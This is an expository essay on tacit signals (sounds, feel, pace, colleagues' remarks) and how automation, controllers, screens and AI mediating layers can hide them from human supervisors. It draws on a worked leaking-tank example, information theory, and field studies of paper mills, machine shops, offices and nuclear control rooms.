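# Tacit signals and human oversight when AI stands between people and the systems they supervise

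## What tacit signals are and how a mediating layer can remove them

People who run industrial plants, fly aircraft or drive vehicles remotely learn the state of the machine partly from its instruments and partly from cues that nobody designed for the purpose. An operator at a chemical plant, for example, heard unusual noises from a pump on a distillation column. Inspectors found pieces of metal in the pump from supports inside the column that had corroded and failed. At another site, an operator thought he saw the wall of an uninsulated steel tank moving. He told his supervisor, and when staff emptied the tank they found that corrosion had badly thinned the side. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers described both cases, neither of which involved an alarm, in a safety bulletin for plant workers (AIChE, 2015).

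The bulletin includes these cases because they ended well, and it doesn't count the noises that came to nothing or that people ignored. At the Danish research centre Risø, Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974) reported more general indications, in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, that operators often detect an abnormal situation before any measurement crosses its alarm limit. They gave no figures, but they noted that early detection leaves more time for a correction. They added that it draws on the operator's perception of the particular situation, which the designer may never have foreseen, while an alarm covers only states that someone defined in advance.

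A *tacit signal* is a cue to a system's state that people use even though nobody designed it as an indicator, and often without being able to describe it. The word "tacit" refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that we know more than we can tell, as when a cyclist keeps her balance but cannot say how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as a familiar face, while relying on particulars that we do not attend to and may be unable to name. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they picked the wrong ones.

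A control room designer who asks operators which cues they use will therefore probably get an incomplete list, and perhaps a false one. But Polanyi allowed that people can readily observe the particulars once someone has identified them, so a tacit signal need not stay tacit. Some of these signals were always easy to describe, such as the noise of a pump, which counts as a tacit signal because no engineer put it there to inform anybody.

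### Supervising through a computer

A person who stands beside a machine and works it by hand notices such cues without extra effort. Many people now work under *supervisory control* instead, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment controlling and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, took the term from an analogy with managing people. A boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then condense what happened into a summary for the boss. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff, and Sheridan and Hennessy called its place between operator and process the key characteristic of the arrangement.

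The *mediating layer* is the automation, AI or interface through which a supervisor senses and acts on a system. Examples include an autopilot, a screen of plant readings, and an AI agent that operates software and reports back in prose. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that because supervisors see and act only through the computer, they may not know whether it is adjusting to feedback from the process or merely working through a set of commands.

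### Four groups of cues

Bodily cues reach anyone who is close enough: sound, smell, vibration, heat. The noisy pump belongs here.

Control feel comes through the hands, as the force a control needs, its position, or its trim (the setting that spares a pilot from constantly pushing or pulling). In Polanyi's example, a blind man's stick presses on his palm, but he feels the object at its far end. Similarly, a pilot who has to pull harder than usual to hold the nose up learns about the aircraft, and may not think of the pull as information.

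Social cues come from other people, through overheard talk, a colleague's hesitation, or the sight of someone reaching for a switch. Pilots get many of these cues from the party line, the shared radio channel on which they overhear controllers and other pilots.

Pace, delay and rhythm can also be tacit signals. AIChE's *Report and investigate unusual process behavior!* (2018) describes a distillation step that normally took about 10 hours and ended when the temperature at the top of the column reached a set value. During one batch, the temperature sensor failed and showed that value after 15 minutes. The reading looked right and only the pace was wrong, but nobody questioned it, and the plant had to throw the batch away. Some knowledge of this kind takes time to gather. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on what automation leaves for people to do, Bainbridge (1983) remarked that operators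 who control a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

The groups overlap (a pump with an odd rhythm belongs to two), and none is dependable. The distillation crew had the cue and missed it. In another case that AIChE describes, a reactor that always needed cooling suddenly needed heating because its agitator had failed, and no one investigated before the reaction ran away. People also come to accept odd sights and sounds as normal. So removing a tacit signal removes a chance to notice something, and we need evidence to tell how large that chance was.

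Sometimes the missed clue is a contradiction between ordinary instrument readings, none of which reveals the problem alone. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, liquid was flowing into a distillation column and none was flowing out, yet the level gauge showed the level falling. The gauge had not failed, but the liquid had gone beyond the range it was designed to measure. Ecological interface design aims to make such contradictions visible by drawing a system's governing constraints on the display.

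### Four ways a cue disappears

A tacit signal is lost most simply when no sensor or channel carries it. A level gauge does not register that a tank's wall is shaking, so a supervisor who has only the gauge cannot know. Remote work brings many losses of this sort. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the discussion of a working group on self-driving vehicles, which listed "limited multimodal information" among the difficulties of overseeing a fleet remotely.

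A controller can also cancel the deviation that would have produced the cue. Suppose a tank springs a small leak and an automatic valve lets in more liquid to hold the level. The leak grows while the level reading stays normal. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. Later sections call this silent compensation.

In other cases the information enters the mediating layer and a summary filters it out. A pump that runs steadily at half load and a pump that switches between full load and no load can have the same average hourly load. A supervisor who receives only the average cannot tell them apart, though someone standing next to the pumps would do so at once.

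Finally, the person who used to voice the cue may be gone. Process Industry Informer's *Sounds of the Process Unit*, an engineer's column in the trade press, describes a safety review of some pipework at which a team member imitated the gurgles and clunks of an air pump being primed in a similar installation. The drawings did not record these sounds. If that colleague had retired the year before, the review would have gone ahead without them, and probably no one would have known they were missing.

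There is a good case for some of this filtering, because a complex system produces more events than one person can follow. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore recommended that a system give its supervisor all the information appropriate to a particular decision "but no more". But someone has to decide beforehand what is appropriate, and a tacit signal is by definition one that no designer thought to include. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized part of this problem, noting that the separation between levels that makes normal operation efficient can make it very hard to assess the system's state when things go wrong. Removing the layer and going back to watching would not help either. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens, so rare faults need automatic alarms.

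The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1990) argued in *The "problem" of automation* that the trouble lies in poor feedback and interaction rather than the amount of automation, and that designers should make automation inform its operators continually. If he is right, a mediating layer could in principle restore the cues it removes, depending on how they were lost. A microphone may restore the sound of a pump, but it cannot restore the changes in a level that a controller is holding steady.

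### What an overseer of AI must know and do

AI researchers have also recently come to this subject, by asking what human oversight requires. Langer and colleagues report that participants at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany named four conditions for an effective overseer: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

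Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turned the seminar's discussions into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to mitigate its risks sufficiently, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Monitoring requires that cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. To be able to intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. There must also be a feasible action that addresses the risk.

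All four ways of losing a cue affect availability, the first of these preconditions. Training and better alerts can help a person notice or interpret a cue only if it reaches them. Gaube and colleagues accept that monitoring degrades when relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", but their examples of cues are unusual output patterns, broken rules, confidence estimates and mismatches with external benchmarks. Unlike the noise of the pump, each of these reaches an overseer only if someone decides to compute or record it.

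The European Union's AI Act leaves open which cues an interface must preserve. Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output, and the organisation deploying the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg observed that the Act otherwise specifies little about technical design, so providers have to work out suitable measures.

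### Measuring what gets through

*Oversight bandwidth* is how much decision-relevant information about the system a supervisor can take in and act on in a given time. It has no standard measure. An engineer can count the bits that a communication link carries, but whether a bit is relevant depends on the decision, and whether the supervisor has taken it in is hard to see from outside. Plant managers used to make operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

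Supervisors also do little that an observer could record, since much of their work is deciding to leave things alone. Reconstructing those decisions afterwards is slow. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a study of nuclear plant failures by Pew and colleagues that covered four major events and took nearly 120 hours of work for each, even with reasonably complete accident reports to start from.

Researchers therefore use proxy measures. Detection time is how long the operator takes to notice a fault after it starts. Diagnosis accuracy is how often the operator names the right cause. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will come next. Experimenters commonly score it by questioning people during a task. Workload is usually the participants' own rating of how hard they had to work. These measures may not improve together. An aid may help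 operators reach a diagnosis sooner without making it right more often, and a low workload may mean that information is easy to take in or that there is hardly any of it. For AI, Langer and colleagues list similar measures, such as cognitive load and time to resolution, and add a comparison of the AI system's performance with and without oversight. This comparison comes closest to measuring what oversight is for, but it doesn't show which cues the overseer used.

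Field studies and accident reports show which cues people used or missed in real work, but they can seldom isolate the effect of one cue. Surveys record which cues people believe they use, and Lazarus and McCleary's results are a reason to treat such beliefs with caution. Simulator and laboratory experiments can remove or restore a single cue and measure the difference. But Sheridan and Hennessy warned that emergencies are no longer rare when they are staged, and that untrained participants may not behave like experienced operators.

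## Theory: why good automatic control hides a growing fault

A feedback controller holds some quantity at a chosen value, the setpoint. It measures the quantity, compares the measurement with the setpoint, and uses the difference to adjust a valve, a rudder or a heater. The effect shows up in the next measurement, and the cycle repeats. Thermostats, autopilots and tank level controllers all work this way. The correction doesn't depend on why the quantity drifted. A level controller opens the inflow valve in the same way whether customers are drawing more water or the tank has a hole in it.

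When the cause is a growing fault, the automatic control silently compensates for it, as described earlier. A small calculation shows how much warning operators can lose as a result.

### A leaking tank

A hypothetical tank has a floor area of 2 square metres. Water flows in at 10 litres per second and a pump removes it at the same rate, so the level stays constant. At minute 0 a leak opens, and it grows by 0.1 litres per second each minute. An alarm sounds when the level has fallen 5 cm, which means a loss of 100 litres.

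Suppose first that the inflow stays at 10. After *t* minutes the leak is 0.1*t* litres per second, and the total loss is 3*t*² litres. The total reaches 100 litres after about 6 minutes, when the leak is about 0.6 litres per second.

Now suppose the tank has a controller that can raise the inflow to at most 15 litres per second and, for simplicity, that it matches the leak exactly. It has 5 litres per second in reserve, so the level stays constant for 50 minutes, until the leak has grown to that rate. The valve is then fully open and the level starts to fall. The alarm sounds at about minute 56, when the leak is about 5.6 litres per second and some 9,300 litres have escaped, compared with 100 in the tank without a controller.

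| Minute | Leak (litres per second) | Inflow (litres per second) | Fall in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 6 | 0.6 | 10.6 | none |
| 30 | 3 | 13 | none |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | none |
| 56 | 5.6 | 15 | 5 cm |

Someone who watches only the level sees the same curve in both tanks, 50 minutes apart. Without a controller, the curve means a small, recent leak, and opening the valve will make up the loss. With a controller, the leak is nearly ten times as large and the valve is already fully open.

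The controller has worked as intended, and 50 extra minutes of normal supply may well be worth having. The leak can still be detected, but from the valve rather than the level. Until minute 50, as long as the pump draws exactly 10 litres per second, anyone who can read the inflow can subtract 10 to get the size of the leak.

Real controllers come close to this ideal. Many use integral action, which means they keep adjusting the valve as long as any error remains. According to Stanford University's lecture notes *Integral action*, a constant disturbance then has no lasting effect, so a leak that stopped growing would leave the level exactly at its setpoint. A leak that keeps growing does leave a small error. If an error of 1 cm makes the controller raise the inflow by 1 litre per second each minute, the level will settle 1 mm low, because that error is enough to raise the inflow as fast as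 this leak grows. The level will still be 1 mm low at minute 45, just as it was at minute 10, and ripples on the surface would probably hide so small a difference.

### Where the evidence goes

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that hiding disturbances is what a good regulator does. He imagined a buyer testing two heated water baths for a day against similar disturbances. One temperature record wanders and the other is nearly flat. The buyer chooses the second bath because its record contains no information about the heat and cold that reached it. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty.

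But the regulator has to respond to the disturbance to cancel it, and Ashby's law of requisite variety quantifies how varied its responses must be. Suppose a leak can have any of 50 sizes, and each size would lead to a different level if the valve were left alone. If the valve has only 10 settings, at least 50/10 = 5 different levels must remain. With variety measured in logarithms, the law is *V*(outcome) ≥ *V*(disturbance) − *V*(regulator). To hold the level perfectly constant, the valve therefore needs a separate setting for each size of leak, so the setting reveals the size.

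This works only for active regulation. Ashby also described passive defences, such as a tortoise's shell, which absorbs a blow without responding to it. Size can protect a tank in the same way. In a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres and no controller, the leak above would take about 58 minutes to lower the level by 5 cm, and no valve movement would reveal it.

An experiment with drones shows that a real machine's control signals can contain faint evidence of a fault. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, analysed 247 flights of a four-propeller drone, some with intact propellers and some with 10% or 15% of a blade tip missing. At 10% damage, the drone followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one, but its rotor speeds, which the controller keeps adjusting, had changed. Successive readings were more alike, a sign that a system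 is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. This similarity was higher in the damaged drone than in an undamaged one in an estimated 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, when the drone occasionally went out of control. Chance would give 50%.

Van Beers and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring variables that lie between the controller and the machine. Their measure requires a record of the healthy machine for comparison, and it doesn't show what is wrong or how close the machine is to loss of control. It also took a statistical calculation, so someone glancing at the rotor speeds would probably have seen nothing unusual.

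The evidence in the tank becomes ambiguous as soon as demand varies. An inflow of 13 litres per second may then mean a leak of 3 or an unusually busy morning. An engineer can resolve this with a second flow meter and the conservation of mass:

leak = inflow − outflow − (floor area × rate of rise of the level)

While the controller holds the level steady, the last term is zero, and the leak equals the difference between the two flows. Bartyś (2020), in *The Problem of Residual Compensation Effect*, used this balance to analyse a similar tank, and showed that without the outflow meter, the software has to estimate the outflow from the level, and a partial blockage of the outlet pipe can cancel the leak in the calculation. Bartyś simulated a tank without a level controller in which both faults grew slowly. Without the outflow meter, the check detected nothing for more than 37 hours. The software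 identified both faults about 12 hours earlier when it had the meter. However, Bartyś considered it unrealistic to expect plants that are already running to install the extra instruments.

### What a display can add

Whether better graphics could replace those instruments is a question that information theory can answer. Let *S* be the state of the system, *Z* the sensor data, and *D* what the display shows. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*Z*) is the amount by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *S*, usually measured in bits. It is zero if the data have nothing to do with the state. The *data-processing inequality* states that if *D* depends on *S* only through *Z*, then

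*I*(*S*;*D*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*Z*).

In words, no way of processing the sensor data can make the display more informative about the system than the data already were. The proof is short. One can count the information that *Z* and *D* together carry about *S* in two ways, starting with either of them:

*I*(*S*;*Z*) + *I*(*S*;*D*|*Z*) = *I*(*S*;*D*) + *I*(*S*;*Z*|*D*)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who knows *Z* learns nothing more about the system from *D*, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so *I*(*S*;*D*) cannot exceed *I*(*S*;*Z*). The last term is the information in the data that the display leaves out.

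Suppose an operator thinks a leak is as likely as not, which is one bit of uncertainty. For the first 50 minutes, the ideal controller keeps the level the same in either case, so the level carries zero bits about the leak. Every display that uses only the level also carries zero bits, however good its design, because a display can only reorganise the information it receives. With accurate readings of both flows, the sensor data carry the whole bit, and a designer can then decide how to show it.

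The inequality limits what the display can show. It limits what the operator can learn only if the display is their sole source of information. Someone standing beside the tank may hear water running onto the floor, a sound that is not in *Z* but can reveal the leak while every reading on the screen is normal. An operator who moves to a distant control room cannot hear the water and has only the display, so the inequality then limits what they can learn.

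Reorganising can still be valuable, because the classical theory ignores the effort of extracting information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power and practically none for anybody else. The paper defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that an observer can achieve with the methods available to them. Decryption increases information by this measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that the classical measures assume an observer with no limits on computation.

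Both groups were writing about machine learning, but an operator with many readings and little time is also a limited observer. A display that subtracts the outflow from the inflow spares the operator a calculation that few people would think to do while the level looks normal, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman presented his paper at a Royal Society meeting in June 1989, when people often blamed industrial accidents on "overautomation". He agreed that silent compensation was dangerous, and one of his examples was a China Airlines 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine until it could correct no further. But he denied that automation itself was at fault, citing an accident in which it played no part. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The captain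 had rarely answered his first officer's calls even when he was well, so the first officer did not find his silence odd.

Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automatic. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and wonder aloud what was happening. Norman thought the crew would almost certainly find the problem much earlier this way. Such a remark is useful even if the speaker doesn't know the cause. In a fuel-leak report that Norman quoted, a flight engineer mentioned a gauge reading he could not explain, which was enough to make the captain investigate.

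Norman's argument rests on plausibility, and he said he was planning a formal experiment to test it. His own evidence shows that people can also be slow to notice a problem. He cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and other crew members needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. So a human at the controls is an advantage only if that person talks and the others treat silence as a warning. This is consistent with Norman's view that the feedback is what matters, whether a person or a machine is in control.

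He also argued that designers leave the feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer building a level controller is finished when the level holds. The supervisor's need for information appears only when something happens that the controller cannot handle.

Norman concluded that automation was at an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over from people but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He argued that designers should make it either less or more intelligent. In the tank example, a less capable controller might be allowed to raise the inflow only to 11 litres per second. The level alarm would then sound at about minute 16, when the leak had reached 1.6 litres per second, but the controller could no longer cover an ordinary rise in demand of 2 litres per second. A more capable controller would keep its full range and report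 when the inflow passed 11 litres per second. This would happen at minute 10, while the level was still normal and most of the reserve was unused.

Norman admitted that a single check of this kind is easy to write, but he thought nobody knew how to solve the general problem, because the next fault would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly. Existing attempts also irritated people about as much as they informed them, and he compared the worst to a back-seat driver. A later section discusses whether AI agents that comment on their own work do better. Any fixed threshold also involves a compromise. Bartyś points out that a wide margin prevents false alarms from ordinary fluctuations, but it also means that small faults are missed and slowly growing ones are detected later.

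Six years before Norman, Bainbridge made a similar recommendation, that automatic equipment should also monitor unusual movements of the variables. She argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than degrade gradually as people can, because gradual decline makes a failure harder to spot.

Norman concedes that the crews in the engine and fuel-leak incidents did not technically lack information, which complicates his case. The autopilots physically turned the pilots' own control wheels, so the growing correction was in plain view. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Norman and his colleagues decided afterwards that the wheel's position was not a very salient cue. One informal session proves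 little, but it suggests that knowing about a cue may not be enough to notice it when other work is competing for attention.

Whether a cue is available and whether anyone notices it are therefore separate problems. If no sensor measures the outflow of a tank with varying demand, the supervisor needs another instrument, because by the data-processing inequality no processing of the existing readings can add the missing information. If the cue is available but nobody looks at it, another instrument may make matters worse by adding one more thing to overlook. Norman's term "lack of feedback" covers both cases, although his aviation examples mostly show the second.

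### What operators learn by controlling

Even a display that solved both problems would leave out something that manual operators get from the work itself. According to Bainbridge, they carry predictions and decisions about the process in their heads, rather than the raw readings. An operator might know, for example, that the level will be low in ten minutes because of an earlier change. This knowledge takes time to build up, so a supervisor who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have it and must at first act on minimal information. In the tank example, the level would be half a metre down about 12 minutes after the alarm.

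Practice also affects whether a person can interpret a cue. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Such skills deteriorate without use. When a supervisor who is out of practice takes over and the process responds strangely, they have trouble telling whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy correction. A practiced operator can recognize an abnormal response more easily because they know what a normal one feels like.

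Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand. The next generation would not have those skills, and classroom teaching could not easily supply them, because people learn this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. If that is right, a plant could automate, run well for years and lose its ability to handle surprises only when its older staff retired. Bainbridge gave no measurements of this decline, and some of the research she reviewed suggests that automation can also help people handle problems. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when the abnormal conditions were in the environment, but planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think.

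Her first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or to give them simulator practice where that was not possible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

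Bainbridge also questioned whether better displays would solve the problem. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. A display might therefore be so clear that operators take it in without thinking and learn little about how the process works. She offered this as speculation, and accepted that such a display would still help people react quickly.

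## Field studies of factories and control rooms

Operators who run a process themselves learn much of what they know about it by touch and hearing. Frogmore, a paper mill in Hertfordshire, England, is one of the few places where an outsider can still watch this happen. A small crew there makes paper on a machine from 1902. In *Memories of a Dying Industry*, the historian Krebs (2017) described two stays at the mill. He watched the crew at work and interviewed three experienced papermakers, Jim Patterson, Gary Fuller and Steve Fuller. He also spoke to two former employees and the quality manager of a Dutch mill, and went through twelve filmed interviews from a local oral history project.

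A paper machine pours watery pulp onto a moving mesh. Water drains through the mesh, suction boxes pull out more, and the sheet passes around steam-heated cylinders and winds onto a reel. The crew kept walking up and down beside the machine and reaching between the hot cylinders to touch the paper. Steve Fuller knew how damp it should feel at each point, and paper that was too dry became brittle and caused trouble further on. At the reel, Patterson said, almost everyone who walked past ran a hand over the paper and could feel a snag where a thin spot was forming. Testing the paper with instruments took so long that "you had made 10 to 15 tons of rubbish" by the time it was done.

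The papermakers also listened. Gary Fuller thought the most significant noise came from the vacuum in the suction boxes, which gets louder when the stock is wetter. Krebs uses a distinction from the sound scholars Pinch and Bijsterveld between *monitory listening*, to detect whether something is wrong, and *diagnostic listening*, to work out what it is. The papermakers did both at once with the vacuum, because a louder note already meant wet stock. The engineering crew usually diagnosed suspect bearings, sometimes listening through a screwdriver or a simple stethoscope. An alarm can replace monitory listening without showing the operator the cause of the problem.

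Some diagnoses required both sight and hearing. The dry line is the visible boundary on the mesh where the glossy wet surface ends and the fibres start to show through the water. According to Patterson, the line moves forward when more pulp is coming down the machine, and also when the amount of pulp is unchanged but the fibres hold more water. The two cases look alike but sound different, so a supervisor with only a camera on the dry line could not tell them apart. At Frogmore, the sound provided the missing information, as the second flow meter does for the leaking tank, where a rise in inflow alone could mean either a leak or a busy morning.

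None of this took much conscious attention. Patterson used to read on night shifts, and a foreman once saw him feel the reel, walk around it and correct a thin spot without looking up from his book. Patterson couldn't explain how he had done it. He also told Krebs several times that he had never talked about these experiences before, which fits Polanyi's point that people rely on particulars they cannot name.

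Machinists in West Germany described a similar closeness to their machines. In *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception*, Böhle, Milkau and Rose (1992) compared conventional machine tools, which a worker steers by hand, with computer numerically controlled (CNC) tools, which follow a program. In *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge*, an article on the same research, Böhle and Milkau report interviewing engineers, manufacturing managers, foremen and workers. Machinists at conventional tools listened for whether the cut was running smoothly and felt through the handwheel what the tool was doing. One said a gauge was important only for confirming what he felt with his hands. Machinists also worked step by step, choosing each cut by how the metal had responded to the last.

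Böhle and colleagues call this way of working *subjectifying action*. The worker uses feeling and several senses together, in a give-and-take with the machine, and treats it almost as an extension of their own body. In *objectifying action*, a person stands back, collects exact information and reasons from it. Böhle and colleagues think a felt judgement can succeed where a calculation lacks data, because metal varies in more ways than anyone can measure one by one and even two identical machines have their own quirks. They disagree with an influential theory in the psychology of work that ranked sensory skill at the lowest level, as something that rational thought controls or as a habit that it leaves behind.

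Their evidence is largely what skilled workers and their superiors said about skilled work, and it allows a more modest interpretation. Machinists may be drawing inferences from sounds and forces much as engineers do from numbers, only faster and without being able to explain the steps, but they need to hear the sounds and feel the forces under either interpretation.

### Casings, buttons and screens

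After the 1950s, mills increasingly enclosed their paper machines, which saved energy and kept people's hands out of dangerous places. Papermakers could no longer feel the sheet and had to read numbers from a display instead, though they could still hear the vacuum and smell the chlorine. Krebs describes the result as a new ranking of the senses, with sight above touch and hearing.

The German machinists lost more, because CNC machines took away the handwheel as well as the view. The higher speeds required coolant and made a broken tool more dangerous, so manufacturers enclosed the machines in casings. Workers compared the experience to approaching a house at 100 km/h in a car with buttons but no steering wheel, and having to trust the program to stop it two metres short. On a conventional machine they could slow the cut to spare a worn tool, but on a CNC machine they had to decide such things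 beforehand and could do little during the run except switch off early.

The companies still expected machinists to hear when a tool was wearing out, and workers and their superiors agreed that this skill was as important as ever. One machinist estimated that he did 60% of his monitoring by ear and at most 30% by sight, and said that nothing could be done about the remaining 10%. So machinists tried to get the cues back. They preferred a switch they had to hold down to one they turned on and off, because while they were pressing it they knew what the machine was doing. Some broke safety rules by removing the covers to see the cutting. Others went through a program step by step and pictured what the machine would do.

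Some workers also read the newspaper while listening to their machines. A foreman said, with some surprise, that the work didn't suffer and that reading kept people attentive. A machinist could read while listening to one machine, but could not listen to one machine while improving another's program. But a person with a newspaper appears to have time to spare, and Böhle and colleagues warn that companies may take this as a reason to assign a second machine, after which the worker could no longer listen. Workers therefore gave up the newspaper or hid it.

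Office workers reported similar losses. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) draws on fieldwork in several large organisations, with most cases from banks, bill collection and newspaper printing, but doesn't give the number of people interviewed. The workers' jobs had turned into reading and manipulating symbols on a screen, and they repeatedly complained that the work was invisible and intangible. A typesetter who used to see each line of type as soon as she had produced it no longer knew where her letters went. A bill collector said that if you can't touch a thing, you don't really have it. A bank auditor who now received the branches' figures on-line, instead of visiting and talking to people, told Zuboff, "I may be auditing, but I don't feel like I'm auditing." He found some of the work quicker, but had to build up a picture of the system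 in his mind.

Much of the paper is about morale, but Zuboff also discusses error, arguing that people find it hard to challenge a system's information if they don't know how the system produced it and have no experience of their own to compare it with. A tacit signal can supply that comparison because it reaches the person by a different route from the official reading.

Some of her interviewees made their own checks. Staff at one bank branch kept writing paper tickets after an on-line system had made them unnecessary, because they wanted something physical to assure them that the system was right. A data analyst reworked most of her calculations by hand, so her reports took almost twice as long. The bill collectors' managers had no such check. Collectors who couldn't keep up with the flow of accounts entered work they had not done, so the managers saw high productivity figures that didn't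 match the monthly revenues.

### What a screen can add

In her 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff gave more weight to what computers make visible. In a passage that Krebs quotes, she described the older kind of skill as knowledge "inscribed in the labouring body". Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, reconstructed the book's theory with two research assistants, who coded the text over six months. On this account, information technology can *automate* tasks by carrying them out quickly and accurately. It can also *informate*, by recording data about the work people do through it, and an organisation can learn from those records. To use them, workers need what Zuboff calls intellective skills, which are abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. She argues that with symbols "meaning is not a given", and the reader has to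 construct it.

Two stories from the papermakers show how much the usefulness of instruments depends on the person reading them. In 1985 Steve Fuller helped start up a huge newsprint machine in South Africa with all the latest controls. He had watched its construction and knew where about 90% of the pumps and motors were. He liked the new instruments and found that he could still use some of what his senses had taught him. Patterson described another crew that had trained only on a computer before starting up a new machine. One night a thin spot appeared on their control screen. He said that anyone who had worked on a paper machine for a couple of years would have recognised it as a wire ridge, a fault in the fabric that carries the sheet. The crew followed the manual and never left the control room to look. In the morning an experienced papermaker arrived, shut down the plant and changed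 the fabric.

The screen in the second story had informated the process, since it showed a thin spot that a papermaker once had to find by hand. But the crew did not know what the pattern meant. Patterson concluded that they were not really papermakers, and his story fits Bainbridge's concern about a generation that inherits the controls without the skill. He could explain the pattern in a sentence, though, so a line in the manual might have been enough. The harder cases are those in which an expert recognises a fault but cannot explain how.

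*Operator Experiences on Working in Screen-Based Control Rooms*, by Salo, Laarni and Savioja, provides more systematic evidence from Finland that screens help. The researchers interviewed 28 people, nearly all of them operators, at four conventional power plants and one nuclear plant, most of which had replaced some or all of their old panels with screens. The operators had more information than before and considered it more reliable. They said they responded to alarms and diagnosed faults faster. Electronic logic diagrams made it easier to see what the automation was doing, which is the kind of feedback Norman complained that designers leave out. The new equipment could also improve on a social cue. In fully digital rooms, operators could call up the display a colleague was using and see exactly what he was doing, whereas earlier they could only guess from the panel he was standing at.

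The operators complained mainly that they could no longer take in the whole process at a glance. A wall of instruments shows every reading at once, each in a fixed place, while a screen shows only a small part of the process at a time. Many operators restored some of this order by putting neighbouring parts of the process on neighbouring screens and reserving a couple of screens for displays that never changed. Some admitted that during a start-up they had to leave parts of the running plant unwatched. In a panic, operators at the conventional plants still preferred the hard-wired controls. Yet once they were used to the new system, none of them wanted the old one back.

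A newer survey, *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* by Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues (2024), found even less regret. It questioned the operators of a nuclear unit that had opened in Finland in 2023 with fully digital controls, and 26 of the 30 replied. Earlier researchers had predicted that operators in such rooms would lose, among other things, the feel of the controls, the practised scanning of fixed instruments, and the awareness of colleagues that comes from seeing where they stand. The operators generally said they could follow each other's work, and they didn't regard the keyhole view as a major problem. They had three large shared screens, and the plant had already given them more monitors than first planned.

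This is good evidence that competent people can work comfortably in such a room, but weaker evidence that they miss nothing, because operators cannot report cues that never reached them. Koskinen and colleagues note that the answers did not show which sources the crew relied on for their shared picture of the plant, and they recommend interviews and simulator experiments to find out.

### Picking signals out of the noise

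In *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns found that operators at two Canadian nuclear plants were receiving too much information, unlike the people in the cases so far, who received too little. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer displays. The team observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total.

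*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) concluded that operators' main difficulty was picking out the findings that mattered from a noisy background and following them up, rather than spotting subtle signs against a quiet one. Researchers had commonly assumed that watching a plant in normal operation was a vigilance task, like waiting for a rare blip on an empty radar screen. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention concerns quiet sources, unlike these control rooms.

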